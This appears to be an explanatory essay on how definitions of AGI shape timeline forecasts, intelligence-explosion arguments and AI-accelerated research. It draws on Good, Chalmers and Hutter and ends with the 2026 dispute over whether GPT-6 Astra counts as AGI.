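| High-level machine intelligence | AI researchers | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AGI, by a panel's majority vote | Invited experts | April and May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
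| Automated coder | Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2026 | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The *AI 2027* team | November 2026 | 2027 |

Some forecasters leave the criterion vague or omit it. A Manifold question described in *Forecasting AGI* counts a system as AGI if it can "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can". That is closer to what most people mean by AGI than a list that includes an Atari game, but two honest judges could disagree about whether a system had met it. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts only "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report grades its own predictions each year and requires a check of every condition when a prediction has several. The AGI prediction has no conditions, so whoever grades it in 2027 will have to choose them then.

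### Different questions or different people?

Different people made the table's forecasts for AGI by panel vote and for a general AI system on Metaculus, and they made them at different times. The 20-year gap between the forecasts therefore doesn't show that AGI by panel vote is 20 years harder.

Forecasters can disagree widely even when they answer the same question. LEAP asked when an AI would achieve an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the general public. LEAP defines AGI roughly as the automation of all white-collar work. The *AI 2027* team thinks this may well happen before 2028, while the median forecast from LEAP's experts was two decades later. The definitions differ a little, and the team answered half a year later with new evidence, but most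 of the gap must come from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve.

To find the effect of the definition, we need to ask the same or similar people about different definitions. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the best-known example, in which AI Impacts asked some participants about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about the "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the median date for a 50 per cent chance of full automation was 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI.

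The answers are hard to reconcile. Because occupations consist of tasks, full automation should become possible no later than HLMI, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet researchers from the same pool put it 69 years later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may imagine people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even after AI surpasses them at every task, or may not have thought carefully. The first explanation does not fit the question, which in AI Impacts (2022) is about machines that "could be built". Either way, a change of wording that should have made almost no difference moved the date by more than the time between today and the HLMI date, which is a good reason not to treat either date as precise.

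In LEAP, a single panel forecast both milestones. The experts expected eight-hour software tasks by 2030 and AGI by 2050, and the superforecasters expected them by 2028 and 2047. Both groups put about two decades between the milestones, and the gap would be longer without the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. On Metaculus, where many of the same people probably answer both questions, the forecasts for the weakly general system and the general one are a little over three years apart.

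Comparing forecasts over time requires the same care. The 2022 figure for HLMI comes from 461 researchers and the 2023 figure from 1,714, according to a table by AI Impacts, so some of the 13-year shift could come from a change in who answered. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks individuals for this reason. It shows that members of the *AI 2027* team moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. But an individual's forecasts are comparable only if the milestone has stayed the same. Comparing Lifland's mid-2030 with the team's 2027 would mix the automated coder with the superhuman researcher. Lifland's own date for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

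None of this shows whose dates are right. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, experts somewhat slower, and AI company leaders slightly faster. That should make us suspicious of the most distant AGI dates from the groups that underestimated progress, though forecasting a benchmark a year ahead is easier than forecasting AGI.

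### Extending a trend to AGI

A forecaster can choose a measure of AI progress, extend its trend and mark the level that counts as AGI, instead of asking people for a date. The measure could be the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, which combines benchmark results into a single score. Suppose the best model scores 165 and the top score rises by 15 points a year. If AGI is set at 180, the forecast is one year, and if it is set at 210, the forecast is three years. The forecaster has to choose the level because no point on the index marks where a model becomes general.

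If a typical adult took the same benchmarks, their place on the scale would depend on which benchmarks were included. They would beat today's models at some picture puzzles and do far worse at graduate-level science.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a scale that is easier to interpret. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. A model's 80 per cent time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks for which the curve predicts an 80 per cent success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May 2026 METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

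If the horizon starts at *h* and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*h* × 2^(*t*/*d*)

The date of AGI then depends on the doubling time and on how long a task AGI has to handle. Starting from the Mythos result, the formula gives these dates:

| Horizon required for AGI | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.4 | October 2026 | April 2027 |
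| A working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | April 2028 | March 2030 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | July 2032 |

Requiring a horizon of a year instead of a month adds 14 months to the forecast if the horizon doubles every four months, and more than two years if it doubles every eight. Requiring 99 per cent success makes the forecast date later still. Reliability can matter a great deal because a project of ten successive tasks, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, has only an 11 per cent chance of getting all ten right.

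As a group, LEAP's experts seem to have expected the horizon's growth to slow sharply after 2026. They expected it to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months, but not to reach eight hours until 2030, which implies doubling about every two and a half years. These figures are separate medians, so they may not describe any one expert's view. Mythos nearly reached the year-end figure before the survey closed.

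A system that could match people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, discusses when time horizons "go infinite". This can happen on a finite date if each doubling is quicker than the one before. For example, if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months. A steady exponential trend and one that speeds up slightly are hard to tell apart with only a few years of data, but they give very different dates for the longest tasks.

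Treating a point on METR's scale as AGI assumes both that the trend will continue and that results on METR's tasks carry over to other work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can score the results. A manager or a nurse often has to work out what the task is, deal with other people and wait months to learn whether a decision was good. Success on long software tasks is strong evidence about automating software work, but weaker evidence about those jobs. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and gives a 50 per cent chance of it by 2034, relying partly on METR's trend. He also relies on his own judgement that qualities that are harder to measure, such as awareness of one's situation, are improving about as fast. He forecasts use separately from ability, giving only a 50 per cent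 chance that AI will be doing even half of those jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90 per cent of them.

The AI Futures Project has to assume less, because its automated coder only has to code. It uses METR's horizons to estimate how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder would require. It then uses a model to predict when a company will have that much. Forecasters still have to judge how long a horizon would let a company do without its engineers, but METR's tasks at least resemble the engineers' work.

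The project's forecasts of November 2026 rely heavily on a newer estimate. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. They would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. A milestone 24 months away at the old pace would be 12 months away at double the pace, about 18 at 1.3 times and 8 at three times, if progress did not accelerate further. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary, so outsiders cannot check which of these figures is most plausible. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a little less likely than not.

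### What the definitions contribute

Forecasts of AGI use Goertzel's definition and universal intelligence mostly as motivation. Metaculus's general AI question, once titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, opens with the long-standing aims of AI research and then gives the tests. Replacing that opening with Goertzel's phrase or Legg and Hutter's formula would give forecasters no reason to change their dates, because the tests would stay the same. Similarly, none of the milestones in Goertzel's 2009 survey includes his definition.

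Some of Goertzel's concerns still appear in the criteria. He wanted to count the resources an agent uses, and both AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute include cost. They treat cost as a limit, whereas he divides success by the resources used. A limit works better here because a system cannot make up for failing at most jobs by being cheap.

Forecasters keep Legg and Hutter's emphasis on a wide range of environments but not their weights, which favor environments that short programs can describe. Nobody estimates an AI's universal intelligence to decide whether it is AGI, and these criteria use occupations from the human economy instead. The Forecasting Research Institute requires success in every occupation, so it doesn't need to weight them. As a result, a single occupation in which AI keeps falling short can postpone AGI for decades, even if AI has transformed all the others.

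Psychometrics matters more, at least in forecasts that extend a general index. A forecaster who marks AGI at some level of Epoch's index assumes that the general factor will stay strong and different abilities will keep rising together. If they stop rising together, a system could reach that level while still lacking something that most jobs require. A forecast of the automated coder depends much less on this assumption, because a system that can replace programmers would count even if it lacked other abilities, such as mentally folding paper shapes.

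## Do arguments for an intelligence explosion need intelligence to be one quantity?

Forecasters who expect superhuman AI soon after an automated coder are counting on a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. The British statistician I. J. Good described such a loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) and named the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument has four steps:

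1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, so machine intelligence would explode and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good doesn't treat intelligence as a quantity in the first two steps. A machine that beats people at everything ranks above them whatever weight each activity gets. He introduces the quantity with the word "better". A skilled designer might produce machines that are only better at chess or cheaper to run, and the loop would then stop. The loop continues only if each machine is better at designing machines than the last. It becomes an explosion only if the improvements don't shrink too quickly, and the machines leave people far behind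 in general only if their other abilities improve as well. Good uses a single quantity, intelligence, in place of all these conditions.

### The size of each step

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates Good's argument for a series of machines, each of which designs the next. He assumes a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, then after 49 generations the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

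Whether the gains shrink can depend on the scale. If we replace every score in the first series with its logarithm, each machine improves on the last by the same amount, which is an ever smaller percentage. The proportionality thesis then fails, even though the machines and their order haven't changed. Chalmers acknowledges this and restricts the argument to scales that match our intuitive judgements of intelligence. But those judgements come from comparing people and animals, and are a poor guide to the distance between two machines far beyond us. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that the computer scientist Toby Walsh includes the lack of a clear measure among his objections to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

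### What the definitions supply

Universal intelligence is an absolute scale, but equal steps on it have no known practical meaning. An agent might gain 0.01 by mastering one very simple environment or an enormous number of complex ones, and nobody knows what either gain would let it do in the physical world.

The scale also has a maximum, the score of AIXI. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) notes that, at face value, this rules out an explosion. Hutter uses chess as an example, since perfect play sets a limit there too. If perfect play has an intelligence *I* of 1, we could rescale each player's score to 1/(1 − *I*). A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 then becomes a rise from 100 to 1,000, and the score of a program that approaches perfect play grows without limit. Hutter doesn't regard this as a real explosion, because he thinks the original scale is more plausible for chess.

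An upper limit on intelligence is a weak objection to Good's argument, which requires only that machines far surpass people. Hutter says we don't know where humans fall on the scale. If we are near the bottom, there is room for a change that would look like an explosion to us. He adds that even if we are near the top, a tiny advantage might decide which agent survives or holds power, as a split second can decide a race.

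The psychologists' *g* is even less helpful, because it ranks individuals within a population. On the usual IQ scale, only about one person in eight billion would score above 195. A machine with an IQ of 300 would be beyond the human distribution, and we couldn't use the scale to determine what it could do or whether it was twice as far ahead as a machine with an IQ of 200.

Goertzel's measure fits the loop if most of the weight goes to the goal of designing better AI systems. The score would then rise as the machines got better at designing AI, but it would be a poor guide to their other abilities. With different weights, the same machines' scores might hardly rise.

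Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, tried in 2008 to define intelligence in a way that suited machines as well as people. He called it "efficient cross-domain optimisation", meaning the ability to steer events towards preferred outcomes in many fields without using too many resources. He measured optimisation by how few of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one the agent achieves. If only one in 1,024 is, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimisation.

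Measuring intelligence in bits doesn't account for how difficult a task is. A child can sort a shuffled pack of cards, which counts as 226 bits because it picks out one arrangement from about 2^226, but nobody can reliably call 30 coin tosses correctly, which counts as only 30 bits. Yudkowsky's best reply is that the explosion doesn't depend on this unit. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked instead about returns on reinvestment, that is, whether each improvement in a system's thinking helps it enough to find the next. Researchers can investigate this kind of growth without agreeing on a scale for intelligence.

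### Chollet's objection

François Chollet rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, two years before he published his formal definition of intelligence. He argued that intelligence is always specialised for a situation, and that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. Most of what people can do depends on books, tools and institutions. People with exceptional IQs rarely achieve exceptional things, because circumstances limit everyone. Science already improves itself, since its discoveries lead to better instruments, but Chollet judged that it advances at a roughly steady pace while consuming ever more resources.

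Yudkowsky replied the same year that human brains cope with situations evolution never prepared them for, such as walking on the Moon. A chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn algebra, although its surroundings are much the same as the children's. Differences between brains can therefore matter enormously even in the same situation. AI systems also don't have to start from nothing. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, around 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026.

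Chollet's point about circumstances still holds in a more limited form. A better designer still has to wait for experiments, chips and other people, and any of these could slow the loop, though how much is an empirical question.

### Chalmers's way round the problem

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs a capacity *G* that makes a system better at creating other systems with *G*. For example, *G* might be programming ability, if better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still. The argument also needs *G* to be linked to some other capacity *H* that we care about, such as the ability to do science.

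To state the first condition exactly, let *G*′ be the highest value of *G* that a system is able to create. People must be able to create something with more *G* than they have. And if system *a* has more *G* than system *b*, then

*G*′(*a*)/*G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*)/*G*(*b*)

Suppose people have a *G* of 1 and can build a system with a *G* of 1.2. That system can then build one with a *G* of at least 1.44. If each system uses its ability to build the next, *G* exceeds 100 after 26 generations.

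The link to *H* can be much looser. Chalmers requires only that a large enough *G* can produce any given level of *H*. If *H* rises by one unit whenever *G* grows tenfold, *H* has no limit, but a hundredfold increase in *G* adds only two units. He also allows the link to run through design, so a system could be brilliant at designing happy systems without being happy itself.

This improves on Good's argument because it separates what drives the loop from the effects we want to know about. The problem of scale partly remains, because the condition compares ratios of *G*, so taking logarithms can still make it fail. But a specific capacity may have a natural unit, which intelligence lacks. For example, we can ask how many months a research team needs to halve the cost of training a model, with and without help from a better AI system.

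Chalmers thinks there is a reasonable case that several interesting capacities would explode if nothing intervened. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle to the existence of a self-amplifying capacity. If the explosion doesn't happen, he thinks the most likely reason is that people or machines choose not to build the next system.

### Measuring skill at AI research

Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate for *G*. Public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several company figures for this speedup, and Anthropic published another in September 2026.

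| What the company measured | Company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Anthropic | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| Researchers' own estimate of their productivity gain from AI | Anthropic | About fourfold, in April 2026 |
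| Research decisions on which the model beat human researchers | Anthropic | 50% for models released in 2025, 64% for one tested in April 2026 |
| Share of research computing power spent on running AI to write code | OpenAI | 100 times as large in July 2026 as six months earlier |

Anthropic says Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least the next level down, where AI does large chunks under close direction. None was fully autonomous. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that full autonomy would mean finding a problem, deciding what to do, and developing, testing and deploying a solution without human involvement.

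None of these figures directly measures *G*. A share of work doesn't measure how fast the work goes, and OpenAI's figure describes spending, which could have grown a hundredfold from almost nothing. Lines of code are a poor measure of research. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

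That helps explain why the company's figures seem to disagree. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report says AI has made the company's research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. METR later put the speedup at about twofold. The fourfold figure is also a self-assessment, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) warns that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. The review adds that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it, so a lack of full autonomy is not evidence that the loop is weak.

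### Can the loop sustain itself?

Faster research isn't enough for an explosion if each discovery makes the next one harder. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that Chalmers and other defenders of the idea rely on "undersupported growth assumptions". His 2022 version called the assumptions "implausible", a stronger charge. There is some historical support for his argument, since steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

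The best reply is that falling returns don't stop the loop if research effort grows fast enough to offset them, and better AI adds to research effort. Thorstad is right that the proportionality thesis needs evidence, and Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. But the objection doesn't show which effect is larger.

Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a calculation. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. If a model that used to take 300 days on a set of computers now takes 100, efficiency has tripled. Greater efficiency produces more capable models, which add to research effort, which raises efficiency again. With the human staff and the hardware held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

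*r* × *s* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, or how strongly efficiency responds to research effort after accounting for ideas getting harder to find. The term *s* is how much research effort rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *c* is how many points the index gains as efficiency grows. If the product is below 1, the growth rate falls over time.

They set *r* at 1, because efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year. They set *c* at 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The product then exceeds 1 if each point adds at least 15 per cent to research effort, so that those seven points roughly triple it.

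Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and a fourfold gain at the end. On that assumption, each point added about 9 per cent (1.09^16 is about 4), which is below the threshold. If the gain were only twofold, each point would have added about 4 per cent. They conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

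This conclusion is uncertain, partly because the 9 per cent figure could be too high or too low. The fourfold gain behind it is probably too high, but the figure is also an average over 16 points. If the whole gain had come in the last six points, each of those would have added about 26 per cent. The threshold is uncertain too. The paper cites one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If the other values stay the same, this raises *r* to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so even the 9 per cent average would exceed it.

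The condition itself doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. If Epoch doubled every score on its index, each point would add about half as much research effort, but tripling efficiency would add twice as many points. The two changes cancel, as they would for any smooth rescaling. The condition depends on how much research effort a given rise in efficiency eventually produces, and neither research effort nor efficiency is a unit of intelligence. The logarithmic rescaling that undermined the proportionality thesis therefore doesn't affect this condition.

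The estimate still relies on the index when it multiplies the research effort gained per point by the points gained from efficiency. This assumes that both factors use the same kind of point. If better algorithms mainly raised scores on picture puzzles while research depended on programming, the product would be wrong.

Skill at AI research also consists of several abilities. In some companies' tests, models did better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but did badly at complex debugging. If training has two equally expensive parts and AI can improve only one, cutting that part's cost to nothing only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because of the parts AI cannot improve. Shortages of computing power or data could also make progress stall.

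### What follows without a general definition

An explosion in speed needs no measure of intelligence, because speed already has a unit. Ray Solomonoff described this kind of explosion in 1985, and Yudkowsky later gave a short version. Suppose machines as capable as human engineers take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the new computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. After four years, speed would become infinite, but physical limits prevent this, and faster thinking cannot remove all the time it takes to build chips. Even so, a machine that did a century of ordinary research in a year would transform science without being more intelligent than the people it replaced. Hutter points out that the inhabitants of a simulated world would notice nothing if everything in it sped up equally, though people outside would see the results sooner.

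The claim that AI research could become self-accelerating also doesn't require intelligence to be one quantity. Companies could test it by publishing how fast their algorithms improve and how much each new model adds to research, and the result wouldn't depend on whether anyone called the models intelligent.

An acceleration in AI research would not by itself show that anything else was accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. These play much the same roles as Chalmers's *G* and *H*, and only the narrow ones appear in the condition for a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that fast progress would come first in tasks with easily checked answers, such as software and mathematics, while messier fields lagged behind. Anyone who predicts an explosion in medicine,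 persuasion or weapons design therefore needs separate evidence that ability in that field improves along with AI research. The correlations behind *g* are some evidence of this, but they come from existing models on existing tests and might not hold for systems specialised in improving algorithms.

Claims about how far one intelligence exceeds another are the hardest to defend. Chalmers defines superintelligence as being at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Even if everyone agrees on the order of the mouse, the human and the machine, a ranking can't support this comparison because it doesn't show the size of the gaps. One can still predict that a machine will prove theorems no mathematician can prove, or design a chip in an hour, and those predictions are easier to check.

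## Is one broad definition enough to compare AI systems?

Checking whether a machine can do a particular task is easier than checking whether it has reached some level of intelligence, as a dispute in September 2026 illustrates. On 3 September OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he thought the company had achieved AGI, but left readers to decide for themselves. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

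The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman was using OpenAI's description of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. That description gives no way to check whether a system qualifies. Huang had a commercial interest, since Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and made the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. That doesn't make him wrong, but his claim can't be tested because he gave no definition of AGI.

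Huang had made the same claim to the podcaster Lex Fridman in March. His test then, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, was whether an AI agent could create an app worth a billion dollars, even briefly. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero. An app can succeed through luck or one narrow skill, so passing this test would show little about how general the agent is. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang did not mention the test in September.

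### Which tests had anyone run on Astra?

A week after the release, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) examined both men's claims. Goertzel has chaired the society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI. Because researchers have never agreed on a test for AGI, the assessment collects the tests they have proposed and looks for Astra's results on them.

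The list includes Turing's imitation game and the coffee, robot student and employment tests that Muehlhauser discussed in 2013. In the Lovelace Test, a system must create something its designers cannot explain by how they built it. In the Piaget-MacGyver Room, it must pass any test that examiners can build from the objects in a room. The society also lists a test based on universal intelligence, METR's time horizons, and measures of how well machines control robots, make scientific discoveries and drive cars.

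For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of intelligence. Most of the scores it quotes for Astra come from OpenAI. They range from 97.6 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, to 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. They also include 72.6 per cent for using a computer (OSWorld 2.0) and 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

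These percentages don't show that Astra is better at mathematics than at using a computer, because the tests differ in difficulty. All the tests were also done on a computer, so none of them shows whether Astra could control a robot well enough to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Two scores for one model

The most striking independent result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which a player's score depends on how few actions it needs. A model plays through a harness, software that connects it to the games and determines what it can still see of earlier turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another, the Provider Adapter.

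Astra reasons privately before it acts, and the harnesses differ in what it can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. This is a little like team chess in which a new player of equal strength takes over after every move, with only a short note about the plan. With the Provider Adapter, the private reasoning also stays available, and a summary replaces the record when it grows too long.

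| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra did far better on the lowest reasoning setting than it did on the highest with the Standard harness.

The harness can't account for all of the 99.9 per cent, although The Next Web ran the headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two memory aids raised the score of the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. Astra's results come from different games, so the comparison is rough, but the memory aids alone clearly don't produce a near-perfect score.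 They also contain no hints about the games, unlike the earlier harness that researchers built for Opus 4.6 after studying some of the games.

The Next Web is right about a different comparison, which many reports make, including its own, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol scored its 7.8 per cent with the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7 per cent, which is still eight times as high.

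Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. The human testers kept their thoughts from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with them. The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats every company's model alike, although it may handicap models trained to rely on earlier reasoning. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It now publishes scores from both harnesses.

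In Legg and Hutter's terms, Astra is a separate agent with each harness, because the two agents would choose different actions after the same history. They can therefore have different scores without contradiction. But Huang and Brockman called Astra "AGI", and people who buy access to a model use it with a harness too. ARC Prize also tried PRO-LONG as a third harness. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. As ARC Prize says, Astra and its tools achieved that result together, and the human testers had no such tools.

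Similar confusion can arise between models. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. Even if the proof is correct, its discovery is evidence about what OpenAI's systems can do, and only the checking is evidence about Astra.

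### Different definitions, different verdicts

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra met the efficiency part of this definition on ARC Prize's own games, at least when efficiency is measured by the number of actions. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels.

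Astra was much less cost-efficient than the human testers. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, which is at least $170 a game, since the benchmark has at most 110 private games. The human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. This difference would lower Astra's result on Goertzel's efficient measure, but it does not affect ARC Prize's score.

ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Toby Walsh similarly told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI. Both are right that skill at one kind of task, however unfamiliar, can't show that a system could learn every skill.

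Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, called GPT-6 Astra a genuine advance in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Earlier that year, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who announce AGI mistake good benchmark results for flexibility. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that, after Huang's post, Marcus complained that declaring AGI without first defining it muddied the debate.

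Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, set out a test in a bet at the end of 2024. They listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. In a post reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

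That may depend on the judge. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomly generated challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game that came out after the model's training data ended. This is at least close to the video-game task. But very few well-educated adults could write a screenplay that good, so failing such a task doesn't show that a system lacks ordinary human versatility.

The consultancy Forrester raised this objection but reached the opposite verdict. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra has reached the first of four stages, "competent AGI". Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria a year in advance. But a system can reach the first stage by acting effectively within a specific domain under close supervision,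 so that stage drops most of the generality in the definition. Forrester also says Astra barely meets only two of its three criteria and calls collaboration "the thin leg".

Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do on his own, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He made this judgement informally, without calculating it from his formula.

| Definition or test | What it can establish about Astra | What it leaves open |
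|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's pragmatic general intelligence | How well Astra serves chosen goals in chosen environments | Whether Astra is AGI, because the measure has no threshold |
| Universal intelligence | That learning many unfamiliar games counts in its favour | Its score, which nobody can calculate |
| The general factor *g* | Where it ranks among models that took the same tests | How broad its abilities are |
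| The AGI Score | Which of ten human abilities it lacks, once someone runs the tests | How it would do at a particular job |
| ARC Prize's definition | That it learns certain small games in fewer actions than most people | Whether it learns other skills as efficiently |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Whether it passes eight of ten, once someone tries them all | How general it is if it fails |
| Huang's billion-dollar app | Whether it has built one | Whether it can do anything else |
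| Forrester's first stage | That it is competent in some domains under supervision | Whether it can work independently across domains |

These verdicts can all be correct, because they answer different questions.

### When the weights don't matter

To compare two systems, we don't have to decide whether either is AGI. In some cases we don't even have to decide how much each ability counts. Suppose system X scores *x*(1), *x*(2) and so on up to *x*(*n*) on *n* abilities, and system Y scores *y*(1) to *y*(*n*). If ability *i* has a weight of *w*(*i*), X ranks at least as high as Y when

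Σ *w*(*i*) × *x*(*i*) ≥ Σ *w*(*i*) × *y*(*i*)

This holds for every possible set of weights if and only if *x*(*i*) is at least as large as *y*(*i*) for every ability. If Y is better at even one ability, Y will rank higher when that ability gets nearly all the weight. X dominates Y when X is at least as good at every ability and better at one or more.

GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on the AGI Score. It scored at least as high on all ten abilities, so changing the weights could not reverse their order. Such dominance is less common between the best models of the same period. According to TechSpot (2026), Astra's scores were nearly perfect on several tests but trailed those of Anthropic's Claude in other areas. Someone who cares mostly about those areas can reasonably prefer Claude.

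Dominance on a list of abilities also depends on the list. GPT-5 might no longer dominate GPT-4 if we added a test of something that GPT-4 did better, such as answering cheaply. In the extreme case, where the list includes all computable environments, no agent dominates any other.

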